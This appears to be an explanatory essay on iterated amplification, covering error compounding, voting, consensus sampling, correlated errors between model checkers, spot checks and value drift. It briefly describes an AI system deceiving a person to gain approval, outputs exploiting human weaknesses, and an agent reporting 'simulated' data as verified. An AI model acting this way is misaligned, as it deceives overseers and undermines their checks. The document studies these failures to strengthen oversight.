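H makes an error by misjudging good subanswers, for instance by counting the cost of a tunnel twice. The split causes an error when a subquestion is missing or misdirected, even if every subanswer is right and H weighs them sensibly. For example, GPT-5-mini split a question about a deceptive AI tutor into ten subtasks about gardening. Training adds an error when the aided person's answer is right but the new X fails to learn it.

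To tell these errors apart, a tester can first give H subanswers that experts have confirmed. If H still gets the question wrong, an expert can judge whether those subanswers contained enough to settle it. If they did, H made the error; otherwise, it came from how the question was split. To find the errors from training, the tester can compare X's answers with the aided person's on questions outside the training data.

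If h, s and t are the chances of an error from H, the split and the training, and H needs all n subanswers, one round changes X's accuracy a to

(1 − h) × (1 − s) × (1 − t) × a^n.

The toy experiments by Christiano and colleagues come close to isolating the last of these errors, because H was played by a program that always split questions correctly. On the permutation task, they measured accuracy separately for five ranges of length, from 2–3 moves up to 32–63, each one level deeper than the one before. X was always less accurate than the aided system it was learning to imitate. The aided system was slightly less accurate at each level than X was one level below, because it needed more than one of X's answers to be right. Accuracy therefore fell in small steps from the easiest problems, where it soon reached almost 100%, to the longest.

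Small losses compound over five levels. If training lost 1% at each level and H needed two correct answers from the level below, X would get 99% of the easiest problems right, then 97%, 93%, 86% and 73% at the next four levels.

In these experiments, accuracy fell with depth but improved over time, as better answers replaced X's early mistakes. Accuracy dropped each time the system moved to harder problems, then recovered. More training could fix these mistakes because they came from training, but it would not have fixed a badly split question, since the program would have split it the same way every time.

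Training also loses information that H used but the transcript doesn't record. Suppose H rejects a tunnel after remembering that the area flooded thirty years ago, but the transcript never mentions the flood. X has to link the rejection to something else, perhaps the tunnel's length, and may then reject long tunnels in dry ground. Extra examples help only if they include cases where length and flooding don't occur together.

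### Random errors and shared errors

An error is random if a second independent attempt would probably not repeat it, and shared if all copies of X make it on the same question or if H and X both make it. The two kinds look the same in a single answer, but training affects them very differently.

Richard Möhn, with funding and advice from Christiano, modified the code from the 2018 experiments to make the overseer fail. The overseer is the aided system that produces X's training answers. X learned to be more reliable than this overseer. In the original experiments, X was always less accurate than the aided system, but the original program never made mistakes, so training had much less noise to remove.

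Möhn trained a tiny model on easy tasks, with little data and short training runs, so that he could find mistakes in his set-up quickly. He described this result as the only encouraging one. The others either confirmed what he already understood about the code or were useless because of his mistakes. He planned to continue with reinforcement learning, but left alignment research in 2020. His result shows that training can remove an overseer's errors, but not how often it would do so with real people.

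The likely explanation is averaging, and *Transcendence* (2024) proves a simple version of it, in which an expert usually gives a correct answer but sometimes picks at random from all possible answers. A model that learns from this expert can outperform them if it samples at a low temperature, which makes it favour its most probable answer.

For example, suppose there are ten possible answers and the expert picks at random 20% of the time, so the expert gives the right answer 82% of the time and each wrong answer 2% of the time. A model that copies these frequencies is also right 82% of the time, but a model that always gives the expert's most common answer is right every time. The second model needs to see enough similar questions to distinguish the expert's rule from random mistakes.

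The same process makes consistent mistakes worse. If H forgets wheelchair access in 60% of comparisons between transit designs, an X that always gives the most common kind of answer will ignore wheelchair access every time.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) extends the averaging argument to several experts, provided that their errors are uncorrelated, they have all worked on the same range of questions, and the model's test questions fall within that range. So a large team can provide good training data even if each member is careless, as long as they make different mistakes. In amplification, the condition on test questions fails whenever H starts asking X a kind of question that wasn't in the training set.

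Using different models as assistants may not provide much independence either. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures how much models' mistakes overlap after allowing for chance, and finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also favour models that resemble them. If models' mistakes keep becoming more similar, a developer who upgrades X each round will see fewer errors, but another model may miss a larger share of those that remain.

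### How a hidden error spreads

A shared error is most dangerous when nobody notices it. Suppose the first X underestimates the cost of maintaining tunnels by 10% because the records H used to teach it left out the cost of pumping water. In the next round, every copy of X has the same gap. H asks one copy for total costs, another how often such projects go over budget, and a third what similar cities spend, and all three answers make tunnels look better than they should. Because the answers agree, H has no reason to look further.

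The next X learns from H's conclusions as well as from the cost figures. It underestimates maintenance costs, recommends underground designs, and drafts regional budgets that assume cheap tunnels. Distillation keeps only the answers, not the steps that led to them, so X may learn each of these conclusions separately. If someone later corrected the maintenance figure, X could still recommend tunnels.

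Comparing answers from several copies finds only errors on which the copies disagree, so it misses errors they share. Over repeated rounds, the comparison keeps X close to the current consensus, even if that consensus has moved away from the truth. The obfuscated arguments that defeated ordinary debate pose a related problem, because they contain errors that neither debater can locate.

This argument shows that a hidden error can spread to more answers, but not that the error gets larger. One transit design would cost $1,800 million over 40 years, including $800 million for maintenance. Underestimating maintenance by 10% therefore lowers the total by about 4%, and passing that total through more rounds doesn't increase the error.

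The error grows only if something adds to it each round. This could happen if H started from X's latest estimate and always moved it slightly in the same direction. An estimate that slips 1% lower every round is about 22% too low after 25 rounds. If each 1% slip is equally likely to go up or down, the typical error after 25 rounds is only about 5%. Whether small errors keep going in the same direction therefore matters more than their size, but a test of a single round mostly measures their size.

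The argument also assumes that H never comes across the missing fact again. H could learn the cost of pumping in any round by looking at a real maintenance contract. However, H has less reason to look the longer X has been answering the question, because amplification is meant to save H from checking such details.

### Books and translations

Wu and colleagues repeatedly trained a model on people's judgements to summarise books, and their results show how errors in the parts affect the summary of the whole. The model summarised about 200 passages for an average book, then usually combined the results in three further stages. Raters gave the whole-book summaries clearly lower scores than summaries at any single stage. Wu and colleagues explain that the final score reflects errors from every stage. Errors could also spread between summaries at the same level, because the model read its earlier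 ones before writing the next.

Still, the simple compounding formula would be much too pessimistic here. If 5% of passage summaries contained a mistake and any one mistake ruined the book summary, only about one book summary in 28,500 would be good. Yet over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7. Each stage generally shortened the text to between a fifth and a tenth of its length, so most details, and most mistakes about them, never reached the final summary.

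The same shortening loses details that matter only in combination. Wu and colleagues give the example of small hints, scattered throughout a book, that love or resentment is building. Each hint is too minor for a chapter summary, even if together they make up a major theme. This error comes from splitting the book into parts. Every summary can be accurate, so rating each one against its own source text won't reveal the error.

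The largest model trained on all stages also became noticeably worse between its last two versions, despite more training. Wu and colleagues therefore reported their results with the earlier version. They suggested possible reasons for the decline but left a thorough investigation to future work.

*CycleDistill* (Halder, Jayakumar and Dabre, 2025) repeated training with no people involved after the start. In each of three rounds, a language model translated 20,000 sentences from an Indian language into English, and the researchers trained it on its own translations. The table shows chrF scores for the two larger models, with no example translations in the prompt. The chrF scale runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a translation's character sequences match those of a reference translation.

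| Model | Language | Before | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Bengali | 41.4 | 61.1 | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| | Hindi | 47.9 | 64.4 | 64.5 | 60.4 |
| | Malayalam | 39.9 | 60.2 | 60.7 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bengali | 29.2 | 44.9 | 48.3 | 38.9 |
| | Hindi | 33.6 | 29.8 | 50.3 | 37.3 |
| | Malayalam | 22.8 | 42.6 | 46.2 | 17.8 |

Gemma, the better translator at the start, gained a lot in the first cycle and then mostly held steady. Llama got worse in Hindi in the first cycle, but after the second it was well above its starting point in all three languages. In the third cycle it got much worse in all of them, ending below its starting point in Malayalam. This resembles the tipping point in the earlier calculation, although the two models differ in more than accuracy. The researchers also trained two smaller models on the larger ones' translations, so there were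 four models and three languages, or twelve combinations. Scores rose in eleven of them in the first cycle, seven in the second and two in the third.

Halder and colleagues also found that when one cycle went badly wrong, for instance because the translations didn't match the source sentences, scores dropped by as much as 30 to 40 points in some settings. Later cycles made things worse because the model kept learning from flawed translations. Training on accurate translations could repair much of the damage, but recovery became harder the longer the fault lasted.

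Repeating the process did not help with Manipuri, because the models could hardly translate it to begin with. The scores stayed between about 17 and 19 through all three cycles.

In the translation study, each model learned from its own unaided attempts, so the study lacks the most important part of amplification, the aided person. That person is supposed to add something new each round, which might allow the gains to continue. But the study does show that two successful rounds don't guarantee a third, so a developer should test the model after every round and keep the previous one.

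### Errors within one long task

Other measurements come from models working through long tasks with no training between steps. They show how errors build up inside a single amplification step, but not what distillation would do to those errors.

In an early example, the research group EleutherAI gave GPT-3 nested arithmetic problems such as (2 + (5 − 1) × 8) × 9. The model either wrote out each step or gave the answer directly.

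| Depth of nesting | Right, step by step | Right, answering at once | Share of steps wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 15% | 34% |
| 2 | 39% | 4% | 59% |
| 3 | 17% | 2% | 80% |

Splitting the problem helped at every depth, but one wrong step often carried through to the final answer. If every level had been as hard as the first, compounding errors would have reduced the model's accuracy to 44% at depth 2 and 29% at depth 3. Its actual accuracy was lower because the steps became harder, with longer expressions to copy out and rearrange.

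EleutherAI also tried functions that each used several values of a simpler function, which is more like delegation. Accuracy with splitting was 22% at depth 1, 5.7% at depth 2 and 0.9% at depth 3. The published example of the prompt contains errors (one line gives f(5) as 5 and then as 44), so a better prompt might have raised accuracy. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and its scores are weak evidence about current models, but the finding that deeper problems also have harder steps is still relevant.

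Sinha and colleagues removed that difficulty by making every step equally easy. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Without any reasoning, all but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

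Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, partly because the models were reading their own mistakes. The researchers showed this by replacing a model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors in the history, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. Very large models were nearly perfect after a history without errors but still did worse after one with errors. Models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

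For amplification, this is a reason to give subquestions to separate copies that can't see one another's mistakes, or to use models that reason before answering. It also means that assuming a constant error rate can be too optimistic as well as too pessimistic.

Sinha and colleagues then tested how many additions leading 2025 models could do in one go and still get the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made roughly one error every 9,750 steps. At that rate, three rounds of ten essential calls would fail about 10% of the time, and a fourth would raise this to 64%. The error rate would probably be higher for judging a transit plan, which is far harder than adding small numbers.

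*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of AI agents on less artificial tasks than looking up numbers, namely answering questions and writing programs. It traced the errors in 95 failed runs of six systems. The error that led to failure typically entered 18% of the way through a run, but its effects usually became visible much later. In 74 runs, the agents kept reusing the mistaken belief or plan. The most common origin was a bad decision made with adequate information (42%), followed by invented facts or results (26%). In ten runs, the error was already present when the team began work, because the manager had given it a garbled or different task.

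In 72% of the runs, the agents had received or produced evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. One checking agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. A problem was flagged in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the mistaken belief. Agents usually changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

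These results suggest that errors often stay hidden only because nobody reads the evidence. However, Wang and colleagues examined only failed runs, which leaves out every run in which an agent caught an error and went on to succeed. A language model traced the errors, and nobody measured how well it agreed with human annotators who followed the same instructions. In the 88 runs where people had already marked the decisive mistake, the model placed the start of the failure within one step of that mistake 59% of the time. When the two locations differed, the model's was usually earlier.

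## Correcting errors before they spread

Engineers can make an unreliable computer reliable by running each calculation three times and keeping the majority answer. In October 2016 Christiano proposed reliability amplification, a similar safeguard for amplification. He wanted to guard against failures worse than a poor estimate. For example, an AI assistant might nearly always try to help but occasionally, by chance, give advice meant to do harm. Each round of amplification would make such failures more common.

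### Three copies and a vote

In Christiano's scheme, three copies of X discuss the same question and each proposes an answer. Each copy then approves any number of the proposals, and the system picks the one with the most approvals, breaking ties at random.

Suppose each copy fails 1% of the time, independently of the others. Two or more of the three copies fail together 0.03% of the time, which is rare enough to ignore. Exactly one copy fails 2.9% of the time, and the scheme's value depends on those cases. If the two sound copies can't tell a good proposal from a bad one, the bad one wins a third of the time, and the overall failure rate is about 1%, no better than asking one copy. If the bad proposal wins only one time in ten, the rate falls to about 0.3%.

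A majority vote is easier when there is only one right answer, because the copies that work correctly will all give it. Three copies planning a bus route may propose three different good routes, leaving no majority. In Christiano's extreme example, a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks among them at random. Unless the copies with good answers can agree on one, voting can't bring the failure rate below 1%.

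A plan made in stages also needs to survive the failure of the copy that proposed it. Suppose the copies design a transit network in stages, and one copy's first stage wins the vote. It puts a station where a later line could cross. If that copy fails at the second stage, the other two may not know what the station was for. Christiano proposes that the copies agree on the whole plan and the reasoning behind it, so that any of them could continue it.

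The copies must also be about equally able. A hostile copy that is much more able than the others could write a bad proposal whose flaws they can't detect. Finally, the discussion takes time. If each copy has an hour and spends twenty minutes assessing the others' proposals, it has forty minutes left for the question.

### When voting shrinks errors

The arithmetic is simplest when each question has one right answer and the copies make only random errors. If each copy fails with probability ε, a majority of three fails with probability

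3ε² − 2ε³.

For ε = 1%, that is about 0.03%. If H needs ten such answers and all must be right, H fails about 0.3% of the time, compared with 9.6% without voting. If distillation adds no errors of its own, the next X starts with an error rate of 0.3%, and another round of voting and ten calls reduces it to about 0.03%.

Starting from a higher error rate reverses the result:

| | Random errors, starting at 1% | Random errors, starting at 5% | Questions that defeat every copy |
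|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1% | 5% | 0.2% |
| After round 1 | 0.3% | 7% | 2% |
| After round 2 | 0.03% | 13% | 18% |
| After round 3 | 0.0002% | 39% | 86% |

Voting removes more errors than the ten calls add only below a threshold of about 3.5%. A vote among five copies would raise that threshold to about 11% but require more computation.

The last column shows how shared errors grow. If every copy of X gets the same 0.2% of questions wrong, adding more votes doesn't help. Ten calls raise this part of the failure rate to about 2%, and if every copy of the next X learns the same mistakes, it reaches 18% a round later. An assistant with 0.8% random errors and 0.2% shared ones starts with the same error rate as one with 1% random errors, but after one round it fails about seven times as often.

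Voting increases the error rate on questions that most copies get wrong. If each copy fails 60% of the time on some question, a majority of three fails 65% of the time. Security amplification aims to make such questions harder to find.

### Capability against reliability

Even successful voting costs something, because the copies spend effort on agreeing. Christiano therefore compared two kinds of step. A capability step makes X more capable by Δ′ units and multiplies its failure rate by R′. A correction costs Δ units of capability and divides the failure rate by R. Alternating them can make X both more capable and more reliable if

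Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

The capability gained for each unit increase in the log of the failure rate must exceed the capability lost for each unit decrease. The condition uses logs because the steps multiply and divide the failure rate.

Suppose a capability step adds 10 units of capability and multiplies the failure rate by 10, while a correction removes 3 units and divides the failure rate by 30. With logarithms to base 10, the left side of the condition is 10/1 = 10 and the right side is 3/1.48, or about 2, so the condition holds easily. One step of each kind makes X 7 units more capable and a third as likely to fail. If the correction instead removed 4 units and only halved the failure rate, undoing the tenfold rise would take about 3.3 corrections. These would remove about 13 units, leaving X less capable than before.

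Voting cuts a 1% error rate about thirtyfold when all the errors are random. If a fifth of the errors are shared, voting can cut the rate at most fivefold, and voting again removes almost no more errors. The condition assumes that each correction works as well as the last, which stops being true once most of the remaining errors are shared. Christiano noted that H's own reliability and the quality of the training also limit how low the failure rate can go.

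Christiano thought the condition plausible but far from certain. Capability has no agreed unit, so a developer can't test the condition just by plugging in numbers. But they can measure the failure rate before and after a complete round, and check whether the corrected X still answers harder questions than the old one.

### A million steps without an error

The most impressive evidence for voting is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), where a small language model solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move counts as failure.

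The MAKER system used a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini for every vote on every move. Each call received the previous move, the current position and a short rule for choosing the next move. MAKER collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, and it finished the puzzle without an error.

If only one wrong answer competes with the right one, and each vote is right with probability p, the right answer wins a race to be k votes ahead with probability

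1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Suppose each vote is right 99.9% of the time. With one vote per move, the model would almost certainly make a mistake in a million moves. If it keeps voting on each move until one option is two votes ahead, it has a 35% chance of a perfect run. With a lead of three votes, the chance is 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer puzzle would need just a few more votes per move.

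MAKER also discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were right only about 90% of the time. Discarding such answers barely changed the average error rate because they were uncommon, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. One move still needed 18 votes. In the published wrong answers for that move, the model treated the bottom disk on a peg as the top one.

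Several features of the puzzle made this possible. A known rule divides the task into single moves, and each move has one right answer, so it is easy to tell whether two votes match. The researchers could also work out the correct moves in advance and measure the model's error rate on a sample before starting. Voting on long runs of moves would have been much harder. If each move is right 90% of the time, a run of a hundred is right only about once in 38,000 attempts, so the votes would hardly ever agree.

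Meyerson and colleagues distinguish between having an idea and carrying it out, and say their main experiment tested only the second. In amplification, H has to work out how to split a question, and two good forecasts of how many people will ride a tram are unlikely to match exactly. MAKER also involved no training between steps, so it doesn't show whether a corrected answer would survive distillation. In a smaller experiment on long multiplication, copies of the model proposed ways to split a problem and voted on which to use. The system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But multiplication has well-known ways to split a problem, and each problem has a single right answer.

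Voting can fail when a few steps are much harder than the rest. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) used similar voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of coloured pieces swap places along a row. Again the model received the winning strategy. OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded in 76% of runs with 11 pieces in each block, 16% with 12, and none with 13, although the 13-piece puzzle has only 195 moves. On a few moves the model was wrong more than half the time, so extra votes only confirmed the mistake. GPT-5.2 always succeeded with 14 pieces, never with 15, and 96% of the time with 16, so the total number of moves can't explain its failures.

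Pushkin and Abbé fixed many of these failures by having the model plan further ahead when the first votes on a move disagreed. The model planned eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it, and the system then took votes on the current move from those longer plans. This raised o4-mini's success rate with 13 pieces from zero to 76%, and GPT-5.2's with 15 pieces from zero to 100%. However, the system looks ahead only when the copies disagree, so it would still accept a wrong move that every copy chose.

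This is a reason not to make subquestions in amplification as small as possible. A copy that estimates only a tunnel's cost may repeat a mistake it would notice if it also had to explain how the tunnel fits into the budget.

### Correcting open-ended answers

Copies don't have to write the same answer if they can judge one another's. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol propose a system in which one model writes an answer and several others vote on whether it is acceptable. If too few approve, the first model writes a new answer. Suppose 5% of its answers are bad, and the voters approve 90% of the good ones and 2% of the bad ones. Then only about 0.1% of the approved answers are bad. This improvement depends on the voters being able to recognise a bad answer, which is also the crucial assumption in Christiano's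 scheme.

Some dangers may be impossible to recognise by inspection, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary picture. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, therefore compare how likely each model was to produce an answer. The method works as follows:

1. The system picks one of several models at random and has it write an answer.
2. Every model calculates the probability that it would have written exactly that answer.
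3. The system takes the average of the s lowest probabilities and divides it by the average of them all. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to this ratio.
4. If it rejects the answer, it tries again, up to R times, and then gives no answer.

Here s is the number of models the developer assumes are safe, without knowing which ones. With three models and s = 2, an answer that only one model could have written has a ratio of zero, so the system always rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average for the s safest models. If those models give an unsafe answer once in a million and R is 100, the chance is at most one in 10,000.

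This method needs no definition of "unsafe" and no judge. But safe models may rarely give similar probabilities to the same long answer, and then the system mostly gives no answer. It also rejects a brilliant idea that only one model would have produced. In terms of Christiano's condition, it could make the system much more reliable but far less capable.

### How much different models' errors overlap

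Checkers are most useful when they make different mistakes from the model they check. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 models and nine sets of problems. They measured how much accuracy improved when a model kept generating answers until its checker accepted one. The gains were largest when the checker came from a different family of models and smallest when a model checked itself. Stronger models were also more likely to accept wrong answers that they or other models in their family had written.

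This is a concern for amplification, where the obvious checker is another copy of X, because X's checks on its own work may become less useful as X improves. A different model could help, but it would not meet Christiano's requirement of equal ability if it were much weaker or stronger than X.

Even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers allowed for models sharing a company or design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that a strong model learns more from a weaker model's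 labels when the two make different mistakes. Shared mistakes can therefore reduce how much the next model learns, as well as how many errors a checker catches.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why choosing a different family may help less than it seems to. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim at the rate

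p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If one model accepts 10% of false claims, another accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims will get past both. With an error correlation of 0.36, that share would be 2.9%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce it to 2.2%. Halving both models' error rates instead, while keeping the correlation at 0.36, would reduce it to about 1.4%.

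Those two correlations are averages for same-family and different-family pairs. Gorbett and colleagues measured them by using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in different-family pairs. With another type of classifier, different-family pairs did slightly worse. A developer choosing a checker should therefore measure how often it misses X's actual errors, rather than rely on which company made it.

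Some errors that two models share can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they both accept the true claim too. The test proves 6 shared errors and misses the other 4. It works on questions too hard for any expert, but it detects few errors in a model that has learned to be consistently wrong.

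Adding more models brings diminishing returns. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) describes a test in which nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. People's votes on the same sentences were more independent. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable readings.

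A system that has to pick one of its models' answers can't succeed on questions that every model gets wrong. Chen (2026) measured this in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* with 67 models from 21 providers. All the models failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, about twice as many as the overlap between pairs of models would suggest. The rate was 7.9% for programming tasks and 12.7% for science questions that models answered in their own words. These figures rest on small samples. The mathematics result comes from 17 problems, and the true rate could be from 3% to 8%.

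When every model gets a question wrong, the answer key may be mistaken. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models missed. In some cases the models agreed because the test was flawed. An expert should check such questions before anyone trains a model to give the official answer.

### Spot checks by people

People are a useful check on models because their mistakes overlap less with a model's than another model's do, as Shi and colleagues found. H can't review everything, but can review a random sample. If a fault affects a share f of the answers, the chance that n random checks include at least one faulty answer is

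1 − (1 − f)^n.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses this calculation to plan checks on whether researchers still understand AI-assisted work. If a quarter of the work would fail a check, 17 checks give a 99% chance of finding a failure. Reaching the same chance takes 459 checks for a fault that affects 1% of answers, and about 2,300 for one that affects 0.2%. Spot checks can therefore reveal that a process is going badly wrong, but they are likely to miss the rare shared errors that cause trouble several rounds later.

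These checks need to cover every level of a split question, not just the bottom one, where most of the answers are. If a fault affects 3% of the answers at a level, a hundred random checks there have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty answer. Checking answers that seem suspicious is also sensible, but H should keep those results separate, because only the random sample shows whether the overall error rate is changing.

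Checking also depends on what the checker can see. Wu and colleagues noted that their raters saw only the text the model had received, and might have resolved confusing or contradictory passages if they could have consulted the book. In a spot check, H can compare a high-level summary with the original chapters, or a total cost with the contracts behind it.

Careful people still miss errors. *PaperAnchor* (2026) examined 300 numbers that an AI agent had added to research papers, and two model auditors agreed that 13 were wrong. A person who recalculated them from the raw files accepted 6 of the 13 as correct. In three of those cases, the person treated written notes in a results file as evidence, which the instructions had not clearly ruled out. If 3% of the items at a level are faulty, a hundred checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one fault when H recognises every fault, but a 78%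 chance when H recognises only half.

A program may be the best option for checks it can do. Of 13 errors that the person in *PaperAnchor* found, automatic recalculation caught 11 and a model auditor caught 2. The comparison is biased towards recalculation, because the person reviewed more of the numbers it had flagged than of those it had passed. Still, it makes sense for a program to check the sums in a transit budget, which saves H's time for judging whether the budget includes the right things.

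*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) divides the work in a similar way. Its system translates mathematics into a form that a proof checker can read, and people must approve each stage. AI auditors correct simple mistakes and explain harder ones, such as a hidden assumption, to an expert, who decides how to resolve them. This saves a lot of expert time, but the expert would not see a mistake that the auditors wrongly considered simple. Some of H's random checks should therefore cover cases the auditors settled themselves.

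Small samples can be falsely reassuring. Even if a reviewer finds no errors in 30 random papers, the true error rate could be nearly 10%. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a system that gathers and analyses research papers, the researchers reviewed 30 papers at each of three stages, which they fairly call a sanity check. An AI auditor from another model family checked its own samples of 30 and agreed with 90% of the system's decisions about which papers to consider and 83% of those made after reading them.

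### Feedback on steps as well as results

X can reach the right answer for a bad reason. Suppose it recommends the better transit design only because it has swapped the two construction budgets. If H approves the recommendation, the next X may learn to make the same mistake in a case where it leads to the wrong answer. H can prevent this by giving feedback on the steps as well as the conclusion.

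Research on mathematics shows that this can work. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained some models on whether the final answer was right, and others on people's worked solutions. The simplest model of each kind got a similar share of final answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. But the first model reached 19.8% of its right answers through a faulty step, compared with 11.4% for the second. For the best model trained using people's labels for individual steps, the share was 3.8%. The raters often disagreed about which steps were wrong, so the exact figures are uncertain.

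*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that feedback on steps also led to more correct final answers in mathematics, with every amount of training data it tested. A large model supplied the feedback in this comparison and could label far more solutions than people could have. The advantage may grow with the length of the task. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) points out that a single verdict at the end of a long task gives little information about which step went wrong.

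Labelling every step takes a lot of work, but a model may learn to judge steps from final results alone. Uesato and colleagues were surprised to find that a reward model trained only on final results agreed more closely with people's labels for the steps than with the results. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar idea. It trains a checker to label each step and then predict whether the final answer is right, and rewards it only for the prediction. If judging the steps well helps the checker predict the result, it should learn to do both. This approach still needs reliable final results, which amplification often lacks.

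It is less clear whether feedback on steps works as well outside mathematics. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) raises this as an open question for medicine, law, language and biology, where reasoning doesn't always follow clear steps. *Breaking the Long Horizon* (2026) scores the quality of each passage in a long piece of writing instead of marking it right or wrong, because a passage can be written well in many ways. Such scores are easier for a model to exploit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for steps that look plausible may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

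In amplification, H can begin by checking the steps that have a definite answer, such as whether X used the right budget or included maintenance. For steps that involve a value judgement, H can say which considerations are missing and why they matter. X's training pairs leave out the subquestions and subanswers, so H has to correct a faulty subanswer while the full exchange is still available, then work out the final answer again and add the corrected subanswer to the training data as a separate example.

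## Keeping the process from drifting away from human values

Drift is a growing gap between the judgements used in training and the judgements the original people would endorse. Spot checks and votes can catch a wrong figure in a transit plan, but a plan whose figures are all correct can still be one those people would never have chosen.

Suppose H scores two transit designs out of ten. The first gets 8 for travel time and 3 for sparing existing neighbourhoods, and the second gets 6 for both. If the two goals count equally, the second design wins by 6 to 5.5. But suppose the weight on travel time rises by three percentage points each round, perhaps because minutes are easier to measure than the loss of a quiet street. After three rounds the second design still wins, by 6 to 5.95. After four, the first wins by 6.1 to 6, and an expert who checked the costs and travel times would find nothing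 wrong.

The outside world can expose a factual error, as a real maintenance contract would expose a bad estimate of tunnel costs. But a judgement about how much a quiet street is worth can only be checked against what people would say about it, and people change their minds, sometimes for good reasons. If H learns that many riders can't use stairs and starts to give more weight to lifts, the original people would probably agree once they knew. A test for drift has to distinguish drift from this kind of learning.

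### How the standard moves

Some drift starts with H's existing weaknesses. People give in to threats, misread confusing screens and fall for tricks. A model that learns to imitate or please H inherits these weaknesses. They may seldom matter in ordinary life, but training for high ratings is likely to produce outputs that exploit them.

Values can also get lost when H splits a question into parts. H may recognize that a plan is unfair when they see all of it, but see nothing unfair in any one part.

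Training for approval adds a further risk. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) distinguishes two ways of using a person's approval. A system that seeks approval after acting can get it by deceiving the person. It has less reason to deceive if it instead asks whether the person, as they are now, would approve of its plan, since they would object to a plan to deceive them. But nobody can inspect every plan, so a learned stand-in has to do it, and the stand-in may judge plans differently from the real person. In amplification, H' and any reward model are such stand-ins.

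Finally, the text a model writes for its successor can pass on habits that nobody chose, such as a cheerful tone or a reluctance to take sides.

H may move as well. Roe and colleagues point out that users' preferences can shift towards the habits of the models they use. If H and X move together, their agreement stays high, so the change can't be detected from agreement alone. This differs from over-reliance on a wrong answer, because H may sincerely hold the new view.

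### Security amplification

Christiano proposes to deal with inherited weaknesses through security amplification, which makes it harder to find an input on which the system behaves badly. He measures security by how hard such an input is to find, because a bad input that nobody can find does little harm.

Each round should multiply the difficulty of finding a bad input. If an attacker needs one day at the start and every round doubles the time, the attacker needs 1,024 days after ten rounds, compared with 11 if every round adds a day. The method also needs H to be reasonably secure at the start, because there is little security to amplify if random inputs often make H behave badly. It removes only the weaknesses that came from H, so the developer has to deal separately with any that training introduces.

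He suggested a method called meta-execution. Each helper sees only a small piece of the input, and other helpers hold the rest and answer questions about it.

Suppose a construction firm sends a long, skilfully written letter in favour of a tunnel. A helper near the top learns only that the letter has three parts and that other helpers hold them. It asks what the second part claims and is told that a conclusion follows from two premises. It can then ask whether each premise is true and whether the conclusion follows, without reading the sentences meant to sway it. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* describes the aim as a group that can answer a question even though no individual considers anything as complex as the question itself.

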